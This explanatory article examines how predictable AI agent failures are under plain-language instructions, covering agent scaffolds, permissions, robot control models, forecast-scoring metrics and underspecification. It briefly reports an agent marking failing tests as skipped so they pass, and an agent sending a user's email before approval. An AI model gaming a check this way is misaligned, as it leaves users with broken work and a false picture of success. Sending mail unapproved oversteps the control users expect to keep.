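# Predictability of failures when AI agents are instructed in plain natural language

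## Background: what happens between a sentence and an action

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or moving a robot arm, rather than only answering. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The user gives the agent its task in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Agents write software, sort files and fill in web forms, and some fold laundry. They also fail, sometimes in ways their users did not expect. How well a person can predict whether, where and how badly an agent will fail depends a good deal on what happens between the request and its effects, most of which the user doesn't see.

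### Agents, chatbots and buttons

When someone asks for help with a messy folder, a chatbot gives advice and the person moves the files, whereas an agent moves them itself. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this handover *delegation*, in which the user gives the agent a task and the authority to decide how to do it. They regard giving that authority as unavoidable because a request in plain language, such as their example "fix a piece of code", never spells out the steps.

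When someone presses a button, the machine does what a programmer decided beforehand. Some software that uses a language model still works this way. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, distinguishes *workflows*, in which code fixes the order of the steps in advance, from *agents*, in which the model decides which steps to take and how. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are more predictable. It recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can say beforehand how many steps the work will take, so developers who use agents accept some loss of predictability.

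Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents at a developer conference as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). A tool is an action that the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) compares tools to sensors and effectors, since the agent perceives the world through some of them and changes it through others. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it outputs a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result.

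That surrounding software is the *scaffold*, which gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Many developers call it a "harness". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that, in the company's programming agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the layer around it. Users tend to experience the two as a single product, but a change in either can alter what the agent does with the same sentence.

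### "Organise this folder"

Claude Cowork is one product that takes such requests. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists sorting a Downloads folder by type and date among its uses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how a comparable agent, OpenAI's Codex, works. The products differ in detail but follow much the same sequence.

First the scaffold builds a *prompt*, the full text that the model will receive, with the user's three-word sentence at the end. Codex precedes that sentence with general instructions for the model, a list of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask, any standing instructions from the user's settings, and a note on the current directory. Each item has a role that determines its priority, and the "system" and "developer" roles outrank "user". Cowork also uses what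 it remembers from earlier chats, along with instructions that belong to a particular folder, which the agent can update on its own during a session. The prompt can therefore include instructions that the user never wrote or has forgotten writing. For example, Anthropic notes that if Claude Code adds a co-author line that a programmer never asked for to their saved changes, the rule may have come from a reminder that the scaffold inserted.

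Cowork then plans the work, analysing the request and breaking it into subtasks if it is complex. At this stage the agent decides what the three-word instruction leaves open, such as whether to sort by type, date or project, whether to rename anything, and what to do with two versions of one letter. The user can review the approach before letting it run. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent can look at files but not edit them until the user approves. But users can skip reading the plan, and a plan of sensible length can hardly list what will happen to each of several hundred files.

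The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool. To organize a folder, it would probably first request a command that lists the files. The scaffold runs the command, appends the list to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, and the loop repeats. The next output might create a subfolder, and the one after that might move forty PDFs into it. Bolin notes that a single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each step depends on earlier results, so the sequence doesn't exist in advance, even at the company that built the agent. Cowork shows progress indicators during the work, and the user can correct the agent partway through or leave and come back when it has finished.

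*Permissions* are the rules for which actions the scaffold carries out without asking. Cowork has three modes. In Manual, the agent pauses for approval. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those that look unsafe. In Skip, actions run unchecked unless they use a tool the user has marked "Always ask". Auto is becoming the default on individual and team plans, so many users will routinely rely on the automated check to decide whether an action is safe. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions. "Always ask" covers only the marked tool, so the agent may get the same information through a different tool without asking.

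Permanent deletion triggers a prompt that the user must answer, but moving a contract to "Miscellaneous" does not trigger that prompt. The move may also be hard to undo. Shell commands are the natural way to move files, and Claude Code's snapshots don't fully cover them. It takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, but according to Anthropic's glossary for the product, restoring a snapshot does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file.

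The prompt grows throughout the task because it has to hold every command and result. The *context window* is the largest amount of text, counted in fragments called tokens, that a model can take in and produce in one call. When a long conversation approaches this limit, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. If a user explained at the beginning how to treat the tax papers, that explanation may be gone two hours later. Rules in a standing instruction file are safer, since Claude Code rereads the project's main file after compaction. In Codex, part of the compacted history is encrypted, so the user cannot inspect that part.

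On a large job, the main agent may also start *sub-agents*, which are further instances of the model, each with its own context window and a piece of the task. Unless a sub-agent begins with a copy of the conversation, it starts without that history and relies largely on what the main agent passes on. When it finishes, it returns a summary and not the individual steps, so the main agent's account of that work is second-hand.

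The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool request, such as "I've sorted your files into eight folders." Bolin treats this message as a signal that control returns to the user, though the main output of a software agent is often what it changed on the machine. For program code, a user can supply a check that the agent has to pass, such as a set of tests. Anthropic points out that without such a check, the agent alone determines when it is finished. Sorting files has no equivalent set of tests, so the user can check the message against the new folders only by opening them and remembering where everything used to be.

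### "Clear the table"

A request to a household robot usually starts as sound. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system, built mainly at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, that does chores such as cleaning up messy tables. Its parts are separate enough to follow one at a time. The user types or speaks, and software transcribes any speech. The robot then works from the transcript, so if the transcription is wrong, every later step starts from the wrong words.

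A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then acts as the planner. It receives the transcript and the current camera images, and it outputs one short command, such as "grasp the cup". It repeats this every second, or immediately when the user speaks. Unlike in the folder example, the user has no list of steps to approve beforehand. Somewhere in this process, the robot decides whether a half-full glass counts as something to clear. The user can object ("leave it alone", "that's not trash"), and the planner takes the objection into account together with the camera images.

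The planner learned to connect requests with commands partly from invented conversations. Shi and colleagues recorded people steering the robots by remote control and cut the recordings into skills, most lasting one to three seconds. They then used another model to generate what a user might have said to prompt each skill.

The short command goes on to a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In simplified notation, the planner and this second network are two probability distributions:

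$$p^{\text{hi}}(\hat{\ell}_t \mid I_t, \ell_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p^{\text{lo}}(A_t \mid I_t, \hat{\ell}_t, q_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the user's request at time $t$, $I_t$ the camera images, $\hat{\ell}_t$ the planner's short command, $q_t$ the current position of the joints and grippers, and $A_t$ the next stretch of movement. The request $\ell_t$ appears only in the first expression because the network that moves the arm never receives it. The planner can also add a spoken reply for the user, which the software removes before passing on the command, so the user hears different text from the command that drives the arm.

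*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the inputs and outputs of a model that controls a two-armed robot. The model receives pictures from three cameras, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and 14 numbers that describe the current state of the arms. It outputs 14 target values (six joints and a gripper for each arm) for each of the next 25 steps, or 350 numbers at a time. Every instruction in that setup specifies the right arm, but the model outputs targets for the left arm as well.

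Not every robot has a separate planner. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, distinguish hierarchies like Hi Robot, where one part passes a readable command to another, from single networks that turn images and an instruction directly into movement, and from paired networks that exchange only internal numerical features. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that was given only the general instruction "clean up the dining table" and had to complete the entire job in a single run. In that setup, nobody outside the network spells out the steps. In a second setup, the robot received a series of sub-task descriptions instead. According to Kadam and Parsa, most vision-language-action models also act only on current input and keep no record of what they saw earlier.

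More recently, general-purpose models have begun to take over the planning, and sometimes the movement too. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots in which such a model plans, monitors progress, calls learned movement skills much as a computer agent calls its tools, and revises the plan when something goes wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Kadam and Parsa mention among the announcements of autumn 2026, control robot arms by writing and running control code. Requests to robots are therefore starting to go through the same kind of loop as requests about folders.

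The user sees only the last step of this process, when the robot's arm moves. That movement may well be the first evidence of how the robot interpreted the request, and if the arm breaks a glass, the user can't restore an earlier state.

### A menu and a text box

Developers test agents mostly on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Qin and colleagues, for instance, compare robot systems on the 42 simulated tasks of a benchmark called RoboDojo. The score is an average over tasks that somebody else chose, so it doesn't directly measure how an agent will do with one person's folder or table. Mittal and colleagues add that an agent can pass its developers' evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the work.

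Menus in conventional software show users what the program can do. If there is no command for sorting by date, the program probably cannot sort by date, and a greyed-out command is currently unavailable. A text box, however, accepts any request, whether or not the agent can fulfil it. Bansal and colleagues put "What can the agent do?" first among the things an agent needs to convey to its user, and they warn that people who do not properly understand an agent's limits may ask for tasks it cannot complete.

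The gap is easy to picture with robots. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes the combination as lopsided, because the language is limitless but the body can do only a fraction of what people do. In early work at the University of Southern California, a language model planning for a robot included the step of setting a microwave timer for five minutes, though the robot could not hear the timer ring. Google's SayCan, another early system, dealt with the problem by giving the model a list of simple behaviours the robot could perform and having it choose from those. The list works like a menu, but the user sees only a text box. If someone asks a robot with a two-fingered gripper to fillet a salmon, the interface does not show whether the robot can do it. Unless the user has some way of knowing beforehand, they find out when the robot tries.

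## What makes a failure predictable

Whether a user could have predicted a failure depends on what counts as a failure. People may judge a finished task by the words of the instruction, by what the user wanted, or by how the user expected the agent to do it. These standards usually agree, so it is easy to forget that they are separate.

### Words, intention and expectation

Suppose a user types "put the 2025 invoices in a new folder called Invocies" and the agent names the folder "Invoices". The agent didn't follow the instruction literally, but the user wanted the correct spelling and would expect any competent assistant to fix the typo. This counts as a failure only if the folder name is compared letter by letter, as it might be in an automatic test.

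Suppose a user asks an agent to sort two hundred scanned letters by date. The agent uses the file dates, which are all the afternoon the user scanned the letters. This fits the words of the request, and the agent works in the way the user expected, moving files into folders and deleting nothing. But the user meant the dates on the letters, so the result is useless.

Real cases are often less clear-cut. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who asked an agent to make failing software tests pass. The agent marked the tests to be skipped. This arguably satisfied the wording of the request, but it defeated the user's intention, which was to get working code, and the user presumably didn't expect it.

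*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes a case close to a pure failure of expectation. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five everyday tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, which the agent did. Participants mostly rated the result a success but regretted that the email went out before they had seen or approved it. On five-point scales, this task got the lowest rating for trust (3.10) and the highest for wanting the agent to ask first (4.65). A task with higher stakes, checking which file to hand in for a grade, did not produce the same response. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the difference to the email being both irreversible and visible to someone else. The effects of those two properties can't be separated with only one such task and twenty students.

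To expect something can mean to predict it, as when someone expects a train to be late, or to think it should happen, as when someone expects a colleague to be on time. Mittal and colleagues use the second sense when they define a delegation failure by how the user thinks the agent *should* carry out the task. Under the first sense, a failure would be anything the agent did that the user had not predicted, so no user could ever predict one. Under their definition, a student who has learned that OpenClaw sends emails without a preview can predict that it will do so again and still object.

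The choice of standard also determines who can judge whether a run failed. Anyone with the instruction can check whether the agent followed its wording, but checking whether the agent did what the user intended requires knowing what that user wanted. Two users with different expectations may disagree about the same run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives this ambiguity as one reason why the classical engineering definition of reliability doesn't carry over to agents. That definition is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions, so calculating it requires an agreed notion of failure.

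### Four questions to ask of any prediction

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general definition of predictability, which is the extent to which someone can anticipate "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as success or safety. Under this definition, a user needs to forecast whether the outcome will be acceptable, but not every step towards it. People use these systems partly because they produce things their users could not, and a user may be unable to guess the wording of a speech but still be sure that it will be usable. Even under this definition, a claim that a failure was "predictable" means little unless we know who was predicting, what they were predicting, when, and at what level of detail.

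The forecaster might be the user, the developer, the agent itself, or a separate program, which researchers call an *assessor*, trained on the agent's past successes and failures. A failure that looks random to one forecaster can be predictable to another. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is. Someone who knows only how winding the road is can predict the first car well but the second badly. For two of the six cars, even a simple formula that uses both factors has little predictive power.

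They build this dependence on the forecaster into their measure of unpredictability. For a single system without memory, it is roughly

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, S\big(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \big]$$

where $i$ is the task, $s$ the system, $u$ the user and $v$ how well the run actually turned out. $\hat p$ is a forecast of that outcome, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of forecasters under consideration, and $S$ is a penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome. Unpredictability is then the smallest average penalty that any forecaster in the set can achieve. Enlarging the set, for example by letting forecasters use the weather, can make the same car more predictable without any change to the car.

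A prediction can cover whether the agent fails, where in the task it goes wrong, in what way, or how badly. Severity may matter most to the user. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong subfolder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Correctly predicting that each agent will fail on one task in five would not help anyone choose between them.

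A failure can be predicted before, during or after the run. Zhou and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before the system runs from those made once there is an output but before anyone uses it. The later forecast is easier, and for a chatbot it is often good enough, since the user can discard a bad answer. It is less useful for agents because their actions take effect during the run. If an agent has already sent an email, a low confidence score comes too late to prevent it. A forecast made during the run could still be used to stop the agent. Rabanser and colleagues list the signals that might support such a forecast, such as a change in how often the agent calls its tools, among the open research questions.

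A forecast can be about the failure rate over many tasks or about a single task. Benchmark scores are forecasts of the rate. A score of 90% may be accurate and still give no indication of whether the agent will fail on a particular task.

### Accuracy, consistency and explanation

An agent that always fails is completely predictable, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and so is one that always succeeds. Between these extremes, accuracy doesn't determine predictability, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures fall on a recognisable set of tasks or on different ones each time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate work on reliability is unnecessary only for a perfect agent, whereas some people expect better models to make it redundant.

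Rabanser and colleagues use *reliability* as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency, which means getting the same outcome when the same task is run again under the same conditions, is the easiest of these to confuse with predictability. An agent can fail on the same ten tasks every time while a new user has no idea which ten they are. Inconsistency still limits how good a forecast can be. If an agent succeeds on seven out of ten attempts at an identical task, the best forecast for any one attempt is a 70% chance of success, and that forecast will look wrong on the three attempts that fail.

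Explainability is also different from predictability. Zhou and colleagues describe a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and ask whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, as opposed to explaining it later. Suppose the robot's log shows that a gate marked open on its map was locked. This explains the failure completely, because an explanation only has to account for the one run that happened. But before the trip, the gate was one of hundreds of things that might have differed from the map, and the owner had no reason to pick it out.

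A system that is easy to explain can still fail unpredictably. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to everything. Its behaviour is simple, but predicting where it will be wrong requires knowing the right label for each item, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve. The same is true of an agent that files every document under "Miscellaneous".

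### Scoring a forecast

Researchers mostly score forecasts of *whether* an agent succeeds. Let $c_i$ be the stated probability that the agent succeeds at task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers commonly use three scores for $N$ such forecasts.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, one sorts the forecasts into $B$ bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence $\bar c_b$ with its success rate $\bar y_b$, weighting by the number of tasks $n_b$ in the bin:

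$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert$$

*Discrimination* is how well the scores separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher score, with ties counting half:

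$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{succ}}\, n_{\text{fail}}} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\; \sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \Big( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Big)$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print leaves out the half credit for ties, so by that formula a forecaster who says "90%" every time would score 0.)

The *Brier score* is the average squared error, and it responds to both calibration and discrimination:

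$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here 0 is perfect. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better throughout.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how predictable their failures are. In an invented example, two agents attempt the same 100 tasks and each succeeds on 90. One fails on exactly the ten tasks that involve dates, and the other fails on ten at random. Someone who knows about the first agent's problem with dates can forecast a success probability of 0 for those ten tasks and 1 for the rest, which gives a Brier score of 0. For the second agent, the best forecast is 0.9 for every task. That forecast is off by 0.1 on ninety tasks and by 0.9 on ten, which gives a Brier score of $(90 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 0.81)/100 = 0.09$.

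| Agent and forecaster | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Failures caught by ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates agent, forecaster knows the pattern | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Random agent, best possible forecaster | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 on average |
| Dates agent, forecaster doesn't know the pattern | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 on average |

All three rows have perfect calibration, so calibration alone would not tell a user where to look. And the bottom two rows are identical. For a user who hasn't noticed that dates are the problem, the dates agent might as well be failing at random. (The table assumes that this user picks the ten tasks to check without regard to dates.)

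Brier scores can also mislead when used to compare agents. A forecaster who always states the true success rate $p$ gets a score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The score therefore improves with accuracy even if every remaining failure is random. For this reason, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *PredictaBoard* benchmark for forecasts of this kind, caution against using Brier scores to compare models. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless summarize predictability with the Brier score alone, so an agent could do better on their measure simply by succeeding more often.

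### When frequent failures beat rare ones

An agent that fails more often might be the better one to have if its failures are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue this using two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but predictably misses many at night. The other performs better overall but fails at random. They consider the first system safer because a person can take over when it gets dark, whereas the driver of the second car never knows when to intervene.

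This seems right for cars, but whether it holds for a given user depends on some costs that the example leaves implicit. Suppose a predictable agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks and the user knows which 20. The user does those by hand, at a cost of $h$ each, for a total of $20h$. A random agent fails on only 5 in 100. Its user can let the failures through, at a cost of $L$ each, for a total of $5L$. Or the user can check all 100 results at a cost of $k$ each and redo the five bad ones, for $100k + 5h$. (Checking only some of the results is never cheaper than the better of these two.) The predictable agent comes out ahead when both

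$$L > 4h \qquad \text{and} \qquad k > 0.15h$$

The predictable agent is better than the random one only if an uncaught failure is more than four times as bad for the user as doing the task by hand, and a check is more than about a seventh as bad. If mistakes do little harm, as when an agent suggests titles for holiday photos, the random agent is better because the user can accept a few bad ones. It is also better if checks take very little effort.

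Checking sometimes takes as much work as doing the task. Someone may have to read a long contract, for instance, to confirm that an agent has summarised it correctly. Then $k = h$, and a user who checks everything the random agent does saves no work, while the predictable agent still saves them the work of eighty tasks. One Reddit user, whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, reported that watching over most of the agent's actions took several times longer than doing the work alone.

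Irreversible failures make $L$ very large, which favours the predictable agent even more, but only if the user can forecast its failures very accurately. The more harm a single failure does, the more accurate the forecasts have to be. If the user recognises only 15 of the 20 tasks on which the predictable agent will fail, five failures get through. The user has then done 15 tasks by hand and still has as many failures as with the random agent. Any check also has to come before the action, as an approval, because an irreversible failure can't be undone afterwards.

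Good forecasts have been hard to get. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple assessors to forecast, from the text of a question alone, whether each of 41 language models, the newest from 2024, would answer it correctly. Most of the forecasts were hardly better than chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The researchers also measured the *predictably valid region*, which is the share of questions one can keep while holding errors among them below a limit, after setting aside the questions forecast as most likely to be answered wrongly. For the best pairs of model and assessor, this region was sizeable when the limit was 20% errors, shrank drastically at 10%, and fell to nearly nothing for limits stricter than 5%. The study used exam-style questions and basic assessors, so it doesn't rule out better forecasts. It does suggest that one has to find a clean division like the one in the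 daytime driving example before relying on it.

Even an imperfect forecast can be useful if some mistakes are tolerable. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which GPT-3, an early language model, reformatted data. An assessor screened out the cases whose estimated chance of success was below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures but also lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

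Rabanser and colleagues used the agent itself as the forecaster. After each task, they prompted it to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, with the full record of the run still in its context. They scored those ratings with the formulas above.

Rabanser and colleagues had practical reasons for asking the agent how confident it was. Companies that sell access to leading models generally don't let customers see the internal probabilities that might otherwise be used to estimate confidence. Training an assessor takes labelled examples for each model, and having a second model judge the run adds cost and delay. The researchers conclude that asking the agent is the only method open to ordinary customers. That seems too strong, since they describe a second model as slow and expensive, not as unavailable. Still, asking is the cheapest option, and its results reflect what such a customer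 could get.

In terms of the four questions, they measure how well the *agent* can tell, *after* the run, *whether* it has succeeded at *this task*. (They score the severity of failures separately, under safety.) A user deciding whether to hand over a task needs a forecast before the run. Zhou and colleagues also have a more general reservation about self-assessment, because a system has access only to its own training data, and other systems' data may hold additional information.

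The measure also uses the benchmark's definition of failure. One of the two benchmarks compares a short answer with an answer key, and the other compares the final state of a simulated airline's database with a target. If an agent sent an email that a student wished they had seen first, the email would probably count as a success under rules like these, and an agent that reported 95% confidence in it would get credit for good calibration.

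The largest omission from Rabanser and colleagues' measure is the user's own forecast. Someone who has worked with the dates agent for a month may know which tasks not to give it, even if it reports 90% confidence on all of them. The agent then scores poorly on discrimination, although that user can predict its failures. Conversely, a user may be unable to predict the failures of an agent with excellent confidence scores, because they never see the scores or trust the fluent final message instead. Rabanser and colleagues list the accuracy of users' perceptions as an open question, and also ask whether seeing an agent's measured track record would serve people better than its own statements of confidence.

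## What an instruction leaves unsaid

Before a run starts, a new user's main evidence about what the agent will do is the instruction they have just written. The instruction is weak evidence if it leaves out much of what they care about. Someone who asks a household robot to wash a jumper may not mention that it is wool. The robot could then wash it hot and shrink it while still following the request exactly.

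An instruction like this is *underspecified*, meaning it leaves open something that affects whether the result is acceptable. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, in which essential requirements are missing, so several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The missing requirements must be essential because every instruction leaves some details open. A request to sort a folder also leaves open which file the agent moves first, but that order doesn't matter. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language, so it isn't a sign of careless writing.

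### Missing, ambiguous, vague or wrong

Ambiguity, vagueness and plain misstatement can lead to the same kind of surprise.

| Fault in the instruction | At home | On a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification: a requirement is missing | "Wash the jumper", with no mention of wool | "Make my photos smaller", with no mention of keeping the originals |
| Ambiguity: the words have two or more distinct meanings | "Put the plant by the window in the kitchen", where the window may be the plant's old place or its new one | "Delete the copies of the reports from March", where March may be the date of the copies or of the reports |
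| Vagueness: a word has no sharp boundary | "Throw out the old vegetables" | "Archive the large files" |
| Misstatement: the words are clear, but the user meant something else | "Water the fern", from someone who means the palm | "Send the draft to Anna Berg", from someone who means Anna Borg |

A user who rereads an instruction may notice that "from March" could go with either noun, that "large" has no lower limit, or that a name is wrong. They can't spot an omitted requirement in the same way, because it isn't in the text. For example, "Make my photos smaller" is clear and matches what the user meant, but the user left out the requirement to keep the originals, so an agent that overwrites them has still complied.

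These faults can overlap. When the user in the earlier example asked for scanned letters "by date" and got them in order of scanning, the fault could be described as an ambiguous word or as a missing detail, since the user didn't say which date. For predicting the failure, it matters whether the user realised there was more than one date to choose from, and the label hardly matters.

### From few words to an unpredictable result

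The reasoning that leads from underspecification to unpredictable failure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The user states few requirements.
2. Whether the result is acceptable depends on many more.
3. The agent has to settle the unstated ones somehow.
4. The user doesn't see how the agent settles them.
5. So the user cannot read the outcome off the words.

The conclusion concerns only the words, since a user who knows the agent's habits may still predict the outcome.

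The argument also needs another premise to reach its conclusion, namely that the user can't safely assume how the agent will settle what they left out. Train passengers, for example, don't see how the driver brakes, but they still expect to stop at the platform because they can safely assume that the driver knows how. Most of the disagreement is about this missing premise, though the listed premises need checking too.

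### Could the user say everything?

Sociologists had reasons to doubt that anyone can remedy short instructions by writing complete ones. Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, asked students to write down ordinary conversations, with what people said on the left of the sheet and what they and their partners understood on the right. He used the exercise to argue that common understanding cannot consist of a measured amount of agreement on certain topics. If he is right, nobody could write out the shared background as a list and attach it to a request. Garfinkel's colleague Harvey Sacks, whom Burns quotes, made the related point that any description is incomplete and could go on indefinitely. Someone who adds "use a cold wash" to the request about the jumper has still not mentioned the detergent, the spin speed or the tumble dryer.

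The anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied this line of thought to machines at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Suchman (1983) called removing gaps from office procedures "an endless task". *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) examined how people followed a computerised help system's instructions for using a photocopier. Suchman borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man goes to the supermarket with a list that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread". The list specifies what he should end up with, but not which aisles to walk down or how to choose between brands.

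Suchman compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. On this view, people are right to keep instructions short as long as whoever carries them out can look around and fill in the rest.

That supports the premise that users state few requirements, but it doesn't show that agents must fail. Suchman considered the problem intractable for systems whose designers fix in advance what an instruction will mean in practice. The photocopier's help system was one of these, and it detected only a few of the user's actions. An agent that lists the files in a folder before moving any of them can learn something about the situation it is acting in. It still has only the information its tools return, and the folder probably doesn't show why a user kept two versions of a letter.

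The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra opposed instructing machines in ordinary language. In his 1978 note *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that formal languages are valuable because a few simple rules exclude most kinds of nonsense. Programming languages had already turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. He wrote that what people call the naturalness of their native tongue is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that users would gain anything if the machine took on more of the work, because communicating with it would create new work on both sides. He guessed that machines programmed in native tongues would be as difficult to make as to use.

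People have since built such machines, so his note is now more useful for its remark about error messages. If a programmer leaves out a value that a command needs, the computer usually stops and reports the omission. An agent can carry out "make my photos smaller" without reporting an error, even though the instruction doesn't say how much smaller.

A formal language is better at removing ambiguity than at preventing omissions. A program that deletes every file older than thirty days is precise, but it will also delete old tax records if its author forgot to exclude them.

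### The burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a thought experiment about an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The Pump has no mind and doesn't accept English, only precise instructions. In the story, an elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in. The child holds up a photograph, has the Pump's scanners match it to the mother's body, and sets the Pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her shattered body away from the building.

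If the child had ruled out explosions, the mother might instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Each further exclusion prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible. Yudkowsky lists what the child would care about: that the mother is alive, that she isn't badly burned, that the rescue doesn't traumatise her and, less strongly, that the family dog survives. He concludes that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

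The Pump did exactly what a formal instruction told it to do, so language plays no part in this failure. The story supports the premise that an acceptable result depends on far more than the user states. It also explains why users leave so much out, since a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building and so nobody thinks to forbid it.

The Pump is an extreme case, however, because it can select any physically possible future, however unusual. A robot clearing a table has far fewer ways to go wrong. The number of unstated requirements that matter depends on what the agent might actually do.

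The story also doesn't show that a machine couldn't know what people care about. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 to correct that reading. He wrote that the example is about how complex human values are, not about artificial intelligence. That complexity matters for what one would have to get a superintelligent AI to *want*, but he never meant to claim that such an AI would fail to understand it.

### The bomb on the wagon

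*Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) describes a fictional robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery. It knows the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to work out that moving the wagon will bring the bomb out too.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions. It has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their last model, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant, but it sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until its bomb explodes too.

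All three robots have what Dennett calls the *frame problem*, roughly the problem of using the right knowledge in time without going through everything one knows. R1 had all the facts, and nobody in the story disagrees about what a good result would be, but it missed a consequence. The Outcome Pump, by contrast, brings about whatever it has to, but it lacks the user's preferences. An instruction can leave out either a consequence or a preference. "Wash the jumper" omits the fact that hot water shrinks wool, and "make my photos smaller" omits the wish to keep the originals.

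Dennett's second example is making a midnight snack. To make a turkey sandwich, pour a beer and carry both to an armchair, a person has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also hold the knife. People don't notice that they rely on such facts, so they couldn't write them all down for a machine.

The robots in the story draw conclusions one at a time from stored statements. Language models don't work that way, so R2D1's paralysis is a poor guide to how a current agent will fail. R1's mistake seems more familiar, since an agent could read a script that depends on a certain folder and then, a few steps later, move the folder.

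### Watching the agent choose

The premise that the agent has to settle whatever the user left open is nearly a truism. Either the original photos survive or they don't, so the agent settles the matter even if it never considers it. It can avoid this only by not doing the task or by stopping to ask.

Some agents let the user see part of how they settle these things, by showing a plan and reporting their progress. But a user who reads "resized 340 photos" can't tell from it that there was a choice about the originals. According to Mittal and colleagues, the agent also determines how to report its actions. They asked 73 experienced users to rate delegation failures, and the failures users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, not a test of what users notice, but they suggest that watching the agent is least reliable for the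 most severe failures.

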